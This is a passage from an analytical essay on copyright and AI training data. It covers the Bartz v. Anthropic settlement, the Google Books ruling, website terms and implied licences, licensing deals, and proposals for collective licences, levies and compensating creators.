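The lawsuit forced Anthropic to hand over the seven million files, and the authors' lawyers used them to build the list of books, as the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website's *Search Tips* explain. Many owners first learned of the copying this way. The class notice, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, warned authors that their books might be in the datasets without their knowledge. This fits the prediction that developers reveal what they used only when another rule, here the duty to produce evidence in court, penalizes silence.

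The administrator then traced owners through publishers, authors' organisations, the Copyright Office and the agency that issues American ISBNs. Notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books. The administrator's costs, including processing claims, are estimated at $15 million, or about $31 a book. For registered books, developers plainly exaggerate when they argue, as they often do, that they cannot ask permission because finding the owners would cost too much. But $31 would still be prohibitive for a work worth $5 to the developer, and the owners of photographs and blog posts would be much harder to trace, because such works have no ISBN and are seldom registered.

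The claims rate is much higher than the 1.3% of websites that Lawenda found had opted out of training. It is also high for a class action, where fewer than 10% of people usually claim, according to estimates cited by Writer Beware. But the owners of these books received a personal notice and could expect $3,000 for filling in a form. The rate also counts books rather than people, so one owner's claim was enough to cover a book, and large publishers could file for thousands at once.

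A class action is itself an opt-out regime, so the owners of the 41,970 unclaimed books gave up their legal claims against Anthropic by doing nothing, and they received no money. Their share goes to the owners who filed claims. If every book had been claimed, the payment would have been about $2,855 a book, so the unclaimed books raised the payment for each claimed book by about $270.

Three appeals followed in August, two from law firms that wanted a share of the fees and one from a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were still expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

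### Who was left out

To qualify for the settlement, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner also had to have registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. As the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* notes, Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, so authors who registered only after reading about the downloads did not qualify.

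Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* reports that the settlement covered fewer than 500,000 of an estimated seven million pirated works. The larger number includes duplicates and foreign editions, so it overstates how many authors missed out, but many clearly did. Two Italian publishers were among those who asked the judge to widen the class. She refused, and struck out objections from anyone outside it. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from those outside the class.

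The excluded authors still have their claims, but most are hardly worth pursuing. An American author must register before she can sue, and if she registered too late, she cannot ask for statutory damages or legal fees. She must then prove her actual loss, which for one book in a dataset of millions may be a few dollars. Registration thus works like an altering rule, because copyright protects every author automatically, but only those who register before the copying get a remedy large enough to deter a developer.

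Publishers commonly promise to register an author's book, and often it was the publisher who had failed to do so. Writer Beware quotes one author who lost the payment for three books because the publisher had not registered them, and then had to give the same publisher half the money for the two it had registered.

That equal split is the default for most trade books still under contract. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. Its half, at $1,500 per title, would be about $21 million before costs. An author whose rights have reverted keeps the whole payment. Publishers have a case for a share, since they own or control rights that Anthropic infringed. Still, many authors discovered that contracts signed years before AI training was an issue now determined who was paid for it.

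### Google Books and owners who stayed silent

A court had rejected a more ambitious settlement in 2011. Google had scanned more than twelve million library books without permission, and authors and publishers sued. Under the proposed deal, Google would have paid $125 million and could then have sold access to complete out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Owners would have shared the income through a new registry.

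Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the Google Books settlement, partly because it would have bound copyright owners who said nothing. He thought copyright law should not make owners come forward to protect their rights when Google had copied their books without asking. Many would never hear of the settlement, and some could not be found. He suggested an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections.

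*Bartz* also bound owners who stayed silent, but they gave up only claims about the past, so approving the settlement ended a dispute. Under Google's settlement, silent owners would have licensed future sales that the lawsuit had never been about. Approving it would have created a new default rule for a whole industry, which Chin thought was a matter for Congress.

Because the settlement was rejected, readers never got access to millions of out-of-print books. Owners also received nothing for the scanning, because Google later won the case on the grounds that scanning the books and showing short extracts was fair use.

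### Can website terms forbid training?

Since an objection does not defeat fair use, some owners have turned to contract law, where fair use is not a defence. A website's owner can prohibit scraping for AI training in the site's terms, then sue for breach of contract if a developer scrapes it anyway.

The owner has to show that the developer agreed to the site's terms. American courts usually want proof that a visitor had notice of the terms and did something that signalled acceptance, and a link at the foot of a page is often not enough. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, the legal analysis of scraping, argues that a crawler that copies a whole site also copies the page with the terms, so the company that runs it has actual notice of them. This is more convincing for the second visit than the first, because the crawler may have copied everything else before it reached the terms. A developer could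 also reply that storing a text is different from reading it, but that reply is weak when the company's product is software that reads text.

A more serious obstacle is that the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim on this ground, brought by the lyrics site Genius against Google for copying its transcriptions. Two years later Alsup dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, that a data company had broken X's terms by scraping posts. He objected that X was trying to control copying of posts that belonged to its users. Other courts have been more willing to treat a promise as separate from copyright, so the outcome depends partly on where the owner sues.

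Even a valid contract binds only those who made it. A developer that gets the same pages from Common Crawl has promised the website nothing. Contract law normally compensates only for proven loss and has no equivalent of statutory damages. The website has to enforce the terms, but it may prefer to sell a licence itself.

Courts have a reason to hesitate before enforcing a term that excludes fair use, even in a valid contract. If one sentence in the terms of use were enough, most commercial websites would add it, and it would restrict critics, scholars and search engines as well as AI developers.

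### Can silence become a licence?

Contract may also help developers. Pomerantz argues that failing to use an available opt-out may come to imply a licence. If a court accepted this, the developer would not need fair use, because licensed use is not infringement. The United States would then have an opt-out regime even though no legislature had chosen one.

The argument has a precedent in *Field v. Google* (2006), in which a writer sued Google because its search engine offered stored copies of his web pages. He knew that a simple tag in the page's code would have prevented this and had deliberately left it out. A federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence.

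But Field knew about the tag, and the decision in his case relied on that knowledge. Few website owners who stay silent about AI training are likely to have chosen silence deliberately. In Europe, Advocate General Szpunar rejected a similar argument about implied consent to live retrieval.

In 2013 a federal court in New York also refused to extend *Field*. The news-monitoring company Meltwater had copied Associated Press stories and argued that the websites carrying them had not blocked its crawler. The judge said that accepting this argument would make owners responsible for preventing infringement. She also doubted that each crawler's operator could infer from an open page what it may do with the contents. An owner who welcomes search engines has not thereby agreed to AI training, and a website operator cannot license work it does not own by leaving crawlers unblocked.

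The argument would be stronger if opt-outs became simple, familiar and specific to training. The robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have promised to respect could help. A Cloudflare customer who is asked about training and chooses to allow it has come close to licensing her own material. A court could limit the argument to cases where the developer proves that the owner knew of the opt-out and could easily have used it. Developers would then have a reason to publicise opt-outs and make them easy to use, which they lack as long as owners' silence does them no harm.

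### Why uncertainty produces deals, and for whom

Until the law is settled, both sides can gain from a deal. To see who is likely to get one, suppose an owner has a 40% chance of defeating a fair use defence, a win brings the $750 minimum for each registered work, and taking the case to judgment costs each side $2 million.

| Who might sue | Expected award | Settlement both sides would accept | Payment per work |
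|---|---|---|---|
| An author with one book | $300 | None | $0 |
| A publisher with 10,000 books | $3 million | $1 million to $5 million | $100 to $500 |
| A class with 500,000 books | $150 million | $148 million to $152 million | $296 to $304 |

Each book has the same legal claim in all three rows, but the author on her own gets nothing because the developer knows she will not spend $2 million to win $750. If she won, she could ask the court to make the developer pay her legal fees, but with a 60% chance of losing, few lawyers would take the risk for one book.

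The United States has a cheaper forum than federal court, the Copyright Claims Board, which has heard claims of up to $30,000 since 2022. But a defendant can opt out within 60 days. A developer facing thousands of small claims would be wise to opt out each time, and the author would then have to sue in federal court, which she cannot afford.

Owners with large catalogues can therefore make money from legal uncertainty, and their deals may also change the law. In 2007 the legal scholar James Gibson described how cautious companies buy licences they may not need, and how courts then treat those licences as proof of a market that unlicensed copying harms. The Texaco test allows this reasoning. Every agreement that OpenAI signs to avoid a lawsuit gives the publishers in Stein's court another example of a working market. OpenAI can reply that it was paying for convenient access or to avoid litigation,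 but the contracts do not always separate these from permission to train.

A final ruling for developers would reduce all three expected awards to zero. Publishers could still sell access to archives behind a paywall, but they could no longer use the threat of a lawsuit to get paid for open web pages. A final ruling for owners would help the publisher and the class at once. It would also help the single author if she had registered her book in time, because lawyers could then take her case with some confidence that the developer would have to pay them. An author who had not registered would have a clear right but no affordable way to enforce it.

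## Licences and levies: who gets paid

Legal uncertainty in the United States gives developers a reason to buy licences. The British Film Institute counted over 79 licensing agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number at about 280 by April 2026. Few individual authors have signed such an agreement. Collective licences and levies are attempts to pay the rest without a separate contract for each author.

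### Direct deals and their prices

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects the terms of deals made between 2020 and 2025 from announcements, company filings and press reports. Most sellers keep their terms private, so the disclosed prices may not be typical.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Disclosed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News articles and archive | Over $250 million over five years |
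| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazines | At least $16 million a year |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Stock images and video | $25–30 million per deal |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI companies | About 200 million images | About $6 million, or 3 cents an image |

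Several of these prices cover more than training. Google can also use Reddit's continuing feed for search, and Amazon's assistant Alexa can summarise *New York Times* articles. The HarperCollins price is a better guide to the cost of a training licence for a book than the *Bartz* payment, which was for piracy.

A book contains far more material than a photograph, but that probably explains only part of the gap between $5,000 and 3 cents. A developer that cannot agree on a price with one picture library can buy similar pictures from another.

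Large developers mostly deal with large rightholders because much of the cost of a contract doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but a seller who allows this risks giving away a copy. Inspection also doesn't reveal who owns the rights. Suppose that resolving these problems and drafting the contract costs $20,000. For a publisher with 10,000 books, that is $2 a book. An author with one book would spend four times the $5,000 fee. A photographer with 5,000 pictures would earn $150 at Freepik's price, so she would not start negotiating.

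Small developers have a similar problem. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies can afford the best archives. Some deals also tie the seller to the buyer. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI services, and the more News Corp builds on them, the more it would cost to switch to a rival.

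Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the people who created the material. That count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the other 17 include Shutterstock, which shares some of the money with contributors, and Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, which is not a content licence. But Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists received nothing from the deals over their work. HarperCollins split its fee equally with authors, which gave each $2,500 a title. *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union. As the theory predicted, whether authors are paid depends on their contracts with publishers and platforms.

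### Collective licences that owners join

Lawmakers and owners have several ways to lower contract costs, which differ mainly in how they treat an owner who says nothing.

| Arrangement | Kind of rule | What silence means | Who sets the price | How an unknown author gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | Property rule | No licence | Buyer and seller | Her publisher or platform passes on a share, if her contract requires it |
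| Voluntary collective licence | Property rule | No licence | A collecting society and the developers | She joins the society |
| Extended collective licence | Property rule for owners who object, close to a liability rule for the rest | A licence and a right to payment | A collecting society and the developers | The society traces her, or she claims |
| Statutory licence or levy | Liability rule | The developer may train but must pay | A statute, regulator or court | A society traces her, or she registers |

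A collecting society licenses the works of many owners in a single contract and divides the income among them. Radio stations have long paid for music this way. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM announced a collective licence for AI. The Copyright Clearance Center has introduced one in the United States, and the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells copying licences to schools and businesses, has announced a Generative AI Training Licence.

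Writers normally receive their share of the CLA's income through ALCS, so a writer has to join ALCS before she can be paid. A developer that considers the CLA's terms unreasonable can ask the UK's Copyright Tribunal to review them.

Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes Real Simple Licensing, a standard that lets website publishers state their terms in a form crawlers can read. An associated organisation negotiates for publishers and collects their royalties.

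Collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU", according to a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire cited by Wolters Kluwer. Collecting societies can license only the works of owners who join, and small creators often don't know about the schemes or have no time for the paperwork.

Low participation can make a collective licence uneconomic. In the earlier example, 1,000 works were worth £5 each to a developer, 800 owners lost £1 each from training and 200 lost £20 each. Individual contracts cost £15 each to make, which prevented any deal. Suppose a collecting society can negotiate a single licence at a cost of £1,000 and administer it for £1 a work. If all 800 willing owners join, the licence creates £3,200 of value (£4 a work) and costs £1,800, a net gain of £1,400. If only 300 join, it creates £1,200 and costs £1,300, a net loss of £100.

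The EU's opt-out adds another obstacle, because an author has to object to training, or let a collecting society object for her, before the society can sell a training licence to her work.

Sag argues that the collective licensing system used by music societies such as ASCAP does not transfer to language models. One difficulty is dividing the money. A radio station can report which songs it played, but a model's answer comes from weights adjusted during training on millions of works, and nobody can list the works that shaped it. A society could pay rightsholders by the number of words or pictures they license, but that would reward quantity over usefulness.

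### Extending a licence to silent owners

Extended collective licensing deals with low participation. A society that represents many owners in a field agrees a licence with users, and the law extends it to non-members, who can opt out. The Nordic countries developed this system in the 1960s. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, considers it for AI training.

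Extended collective licensing lets a collecting society license works by non-members unless they opt out. The UK has allowed it since 2014, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states adopt it where individual licences are impractical. Spain drafted a decree to allow it for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew the decree two months later, after creators protested.

In the example, an extended licence covers all 1,000 works unless their owners object. If objecting costs £4, the 200 badly harmed owners object, and the licence covers the other 800 works. It still creates £3,200, but objections cost £800 and the licence costs £1,800, so the gain falls to £600. If objecting costs £25, nobody objects. The licence then also covers the 200 works whose use does more harm than good, and the overall loss is £1,800. It is therefore as important for objecting to be easy under an extended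 licence as under the EU's opt-out, though owners who stay silent under the licence at least have a right to payment.

Rights owners may never receive their licence fees. EU law lets a collecting society treat money as undistributable if it has not found the owner within three years of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money. The society's members then decide how to use it. An author who has never heard of the licence can therefore have her work used while others decide what happens to her fee. Judge Chin had a similar concern about the Google Books settlement.

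### Statutory licences

A statutory licence removes the owner's choice. The developer may train on every work the statute covers, but must pay a price that it cannot avoid by negotiating with individual owners. Neither side has to find the other before training begins.

Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, examined in 2026 whether collective licensing could work for AI training. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her conclusion that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention. Samuelson considers statutory payments and levies on commercial AI products, but finds that any scheme would have to solve difficult economic and practical problems and settle questions of principle.

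Somebody still has to find the owners to pay them, and administrative costs like the $31 a book in *Bartz* could exceed the payment.

The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) found that a statutory licence with a royalty set by a regulator did best in an economic model that accounted for the cost of opting in or out and how representative the remaining data would be. The U.S. Copyright Office, however, declined to endorse compulsory licensing without evidence that the market had failed, according to Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump’s AI Training Data Solution* (2025).

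International treaties may also bar a licence that covers almost every kind of work. They allow exceptions to copyright only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Wolters Kluwer doubts that such a licence is a special case, though exceptions for private copying also affect vast numbers of works. Fair payment may prevent unreasonable prejudice, but an author still could not refuse a use she finds objectionable.

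Wolters Kluwer adds that a licence narrow enough to satisfy the treaties might cover only the copies made for training. A developer could still face a claim if its model repeated memorised text, so the licence would give the developer little certainty. This argument underrates what developers would gain, because the current lawsuits in the United States are largely about the training copies.

### Levies on revenue

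A levy charges for an activity without recording which works anyone used. Many European countries already add one to the price of phones and blank discs to compensate copyright owners for private copying. An AI levy would take a share of developers' revenue, and a fund or collecting society would divide it.

The mandatory licence proposed in India links payment to revenue. As Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* explains, the money would go only to registered rightholders. An unregistered photographer would get nothing, and neither would projects such as Wikipedia, whose contributors give their work away.

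The revenue a levy is charged on matters at least as much as the percentage. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on AI and copyright, proposed an interim flat fee of 5–7% of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* objected that he had not specified whose revenue he meant, or from which activity. A technology company with $300 billion in revenue, $10 billion of it from AI, would owe $15–21 billion if the fee applied to all its revenue and $0.5–0.7 billion if it applied only to its AI revenue.

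Open Future has since designed its own levy. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, proposes that any company selling access to an AI model in the EU pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund. The levy would cover models trained on publicly available content, wherever they were trained. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

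In return, developers could ignore Article 4 reservations for publicly available content. Owners could still put works behind a paywall and license them individually. The proposal would not change publishers' existing rights over the live retrieval of articles for AI answers.

Collecting societies would distribute the larger part of the fund, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future does not specify the percentages. If developers earned €10 billion a year in the EU and paid 2% of it, the fund would collect €200 million a year. If 70% of that went to creators and other rightholders, and five million of them shared it equally, each would receive €28 a year before administrative costs.

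The levy avoids several problems that weaken opt-in and opt-out. A developer cannot escape it by training abroad, and an author does not have to prove that anyone used her work. Her right to payment also cannot be waived (contract theory calls this an immutable rule), so a publisher cannot make her give it up.

An illustrator would gain these advantages but lose the right to refuse. She could not realistically object by putting her portfolio behind a paywall, because she needs clients to see it. Open Future consulted the European developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had called for a levy earlier in 2026. Both would gain secure access to the open web in exchange for a share of their European revenue. Many creators told the UK government that they wanted a right to consent, and they would probably see €28 as poor compensation for losing it.

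A voluntary scheme can work like a levy, but only on a small scale. The owners of the data used to train GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, consented to its use and have an agreement that gives them a share of the model's revenue. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that a model cannot compete if it forgoes data the law allows it to use, so the owners' payments depend on the income of one weak product. Only a statute could require its competitors to share their revenue too.

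### A licence for when bargaining fails

A narrower idea in the legal literature is to keep a standard, non-exclusive licence in reserve. It would apply only to material that meets three conditions: the material has demonstrable value for training, its owners would rationally withdraw it from the open web if nobody paid them, and contract costs or other obstacles prevent a voluntary deal. Existing deals and fair use would continue as before.

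The owner of a specialist technical blog might qualify if AI answers had taken most of her readers and advertising income. Academic researchers and government bodies generally would not, because they have other reasons to publish. Well-funded newspapers would not either, since they can negotiate for themselves.

A licence that paid only owners who would otherwise withdraw their work from the open web would keep useful material available at a lower cost than a general levy. But it would pay nothing to a novelist who would go on publishing anyway, or to an owner whose old work developers had already copied, since she could no longer withdraw it from them. Someone would also have to decide which owners would really leave the open web, and every owner would have a reason to say she would.

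### Individual consent and the fear of a single seller

Supporters of individual consent want to strengthen the owner's right to refuse. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose an exclusive right to license AI training, which they call a "learnright". They expect the market to produce reasonable payments because AI can learn from so many sources. But Freepik's price of 3 cents an image suggests that competition between sources can also make payments very small. A new right also would not reduce the cost of making contracts.

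The best argument for requiring consent is that some owners lose much more than others when their work is used for training. If a statutory licence paid £2.50 for each of the 1,000 works in the example, the 800 owners who lose £1 would each end up £1.50 better off, while the 200 who lose £20 would each end up £17.50 worse off. A regulator could set a higher rate for the second group only if it could identify them. Some authors also object for reasons that money doesn't address, such as not wanting a machine to imitate them.

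Smith (2025) argues in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* that it is too early for one standard licence and favours private experiments. Experiments can show which terms suit which works, and a statutory price set now might be wrong for years. But while the experiments continue, most owners of small catalogues have nobody to bargain with.

Collective licences also raise a concern about monopoly. A society that sells the catalogues of two competing picture libraries removes the competition that kept their prices down. Suppose a large developer would pay up to £10 million for the society's catalogue and a start-up up to £1 million. If the society had to charge everyone the same, it would earn £10 million by selling only to the large developer but £2 million by setting a price both would pay, so it would choose the higher price and leave the start-up without a licence.

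A price based on revenue lets both developers buy, but somebody has to choose the percentage. The International Center for Law & Economics objects to collective licensing partly because fees are hard to set and coverage is incomplete. In music, the United States has dealt with the monopoly problem through antitrust decrees that have bound ASCAP and its rival BMI since 1941. Although these licences are voluntary, a federal judge sets the fee when the society and a user cannot agree.

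### When the buyer has the power

People who fear a single seller assume that owners would otherwise sell in a competitive market. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite case, a market with many creators and one AI company. They find that even strong individual rights would give creators less incentive to produce good work than would be best for society.

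Suppose each unit of effort by an original creator is worth £100 to the company, and her cost for a further unit rises by £10 with every unit she supplies. The best amount is ten units, the point at which a further unit would cost her as much as it is worth. To get ten units, the company would have to pay £100 for each, leaving it no profit. If it pays £50, she supplies five units and the company makes £250, its highest possible profit. She therefore supplies half the best amount, even though she has a full right to refuse and contracts cost nothing to make.

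Creators who follow common trends come closer to their ideal effort than original creators do, reaching about 79% of it in a large market where all creators are alike. Their works overlap, so the ideal effort from each is already small, and the company gains little by cutting it further. Dai and colleagues call this difference an "originality penalty". The company's low price reduces original creators' effort further below the ideal, but the company does not necessarily pay them less per unit.

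Better AI can make the problem worse over time. In a second version of the model, ordinary creators rely more on AI as it improves, so their works become more alike and less useful for training. The company then lowers the price it pays, and original creators may leave the market. Even an endless supply of ordinary work cannot raise the AI's quality above a fixed ceiling. This result depends on the company paying both groups the same price. If it could recognise original work and pay more for it, those creators would stay.

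Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and divides the money according to what each contributes. A fixed payment plus an amount that varies with effort can restore the ideal level of effort. They acknowledge that their model assumes full information and an intermediary that acts in creators' interests, and they do not present the proposal as a finished policy. The information would be hard to get because, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, tracing an AI model's performance to individual works is computationally intractable when the model trains on millions of sources.

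The model also leaves out two facts that would make its results less extreme. Several developers compete for data, which should raise prices, and most authors earn money from readers or clients as well as from AI companies. In the model, creators make no effort if training is free, but a novelist with paying readers would still write.

### Why paying for data can cost a creator her sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a different effect of payment. It models a platform like Shutterstock that sells two creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. One creator's work is of higher quality. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Customers' tastes vary, and a picture is worth less to a customer the further it is from her taste. An AI trained on both creators'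 work can match any taste exactly.

Without compensation for training, a creator earns only a share of her own sales:

*V* = α*DP*

Here *D* is the number of pictures she sells, *P* is their price and α is her share. With compensation, the platform also divides the same share of its AI revenue equally between the creators who allow training. If both do, each earns

*V* = α(*DP* + ½*D*ₐ*P*ₐ)

where *D*ₐ and *P*ₐ are the number and price of AI pictures sold. Remaining on the platform also costs each creator something. If her earnings do not cover that cost, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

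Luo and colleagues illustrate the model with example values. Scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in pounds, a picture that matches a customer's taste exactly is worth £70 to her if it comes from the stronger creator, £40 from the weaker creator and £55 from the AI. Creators receive 30% of revenue, and staying costs the weaker creator £516. The model then gives these results:

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
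|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | £35.10 | £62.50 |
| Price of AI pictures | £55 | £55 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger creator's payoff after costs | £2,800 | £8,100 |
| Weaker creator's payoff after costs | £0 | £7,100 |
| Platform's profit | £42,900 | £38,900 |
| Consumer surplus | £6,200 | £300 |
| Total surplus | £51,900 | £54,400 |

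Without compensation, the platform keeps all the AI revenue and would like more customers to buy AI pictures. Raising the price of creators' pictures would encourage this, but the weaker creator's 49 sales at £35.10 earn her just enough to cover her £516 cost. If the price rose by £1, she would sell only 39 pictures, earn about £422 and leave. The AI would become worse without her data, and the platform would lose more than it gained from the higher price. It therefore keeps the price low enough to protect her sales.

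With compensation, AI sales bring in £50,875. The creators' 30% share is £15,263, or about £7,630 each, which covers the weaker creator's cost many times over. The platform can therefore keep her data even if she sells nothing, so it raises the price of creators' pictures to £62.50. That is more than hers are worth to anyone, and most customers switch to the AI. If she refused to let the platform train on her work, she would lose her share of the AI revenue without winning back any customers.

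The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so sales change only because creators' pictures are priced higher. Total surplus rises because more customers get a picture that matches their taste. Customers are worse off, however, because the platform charges them the full £55 that an AI picture is worth to them, and those who still buy from the stronger creator pay much more.

At these values the platform earns £4,000 less with compensation, so it would not offer compensation unless the law required it. If staying cost creators more, the platform would have to keep the price of their pictures lower to retain the weaker creator, and it might then prefer to pay for data. Better AI can have the same effect. If the AI becomes good enough, compensation leads the platform to price both creators out of the market, and their only income is payments for training.

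The weaker creator loses her sales under several versions of the model. When Luo and colleagues include the effort customers spend writing prompts, she sells pictures again in this example only if that effort costs each customer more than about £36. If the platform pays creators by quality instead of equally, her payment for data falls to about £5,550 and she still sells nothing. If her pictures contribute very little to the AI, payment by contribution may not cover her costs, whereas an equal split could keep her on the platform. The model takes the quality of each creator's work as given, so it cannot show whether someone who sells nothing would keep making good pictures.

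### If the platform does not need the creator's data

The results depend on the assumption that the platform's AI cannot earn revenue without data from the platform's creators. Luo and colleagues keep this assumption throughout, reasoning that customers can already use general-purpose AI elsewhere, so a platform has to offer something better.

If the platform could sell equally good AI pictures without the weaker creator's data, her departure would no longer threaten its AI revenue. It would still lose its share of her sales, but it would have much less reason to keep her picture price low. Compensation would no longer be the main cause of her lost sales. She could lose her customers even without it, and would then have no training income to make up for the loss.

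A platform that could manage without a person's data would have little reason to pay her voluntarily, and a right to refuse training would not help her much. Only a payment that did not depend on the platform needing her data, such as a levy, would give her a reliable share of its AI revenue.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a similar limit when a platform has permanent rights to work it has already received. A creator who leaves can then withhold only her future pictures, so the platform has less reason to protect her sales. The model best fits a platform that has to renew its licences or needs a steady supply of new work.

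The developer of a general-purpose model usually needs any one creator even less. It has typically copied an illustrator's drawings already, can train without her next ones, and does not set the price she sells her work for. Paying her for training would not give the developer a new way to reduce her sales, although its model may already be competing with her for commissions.
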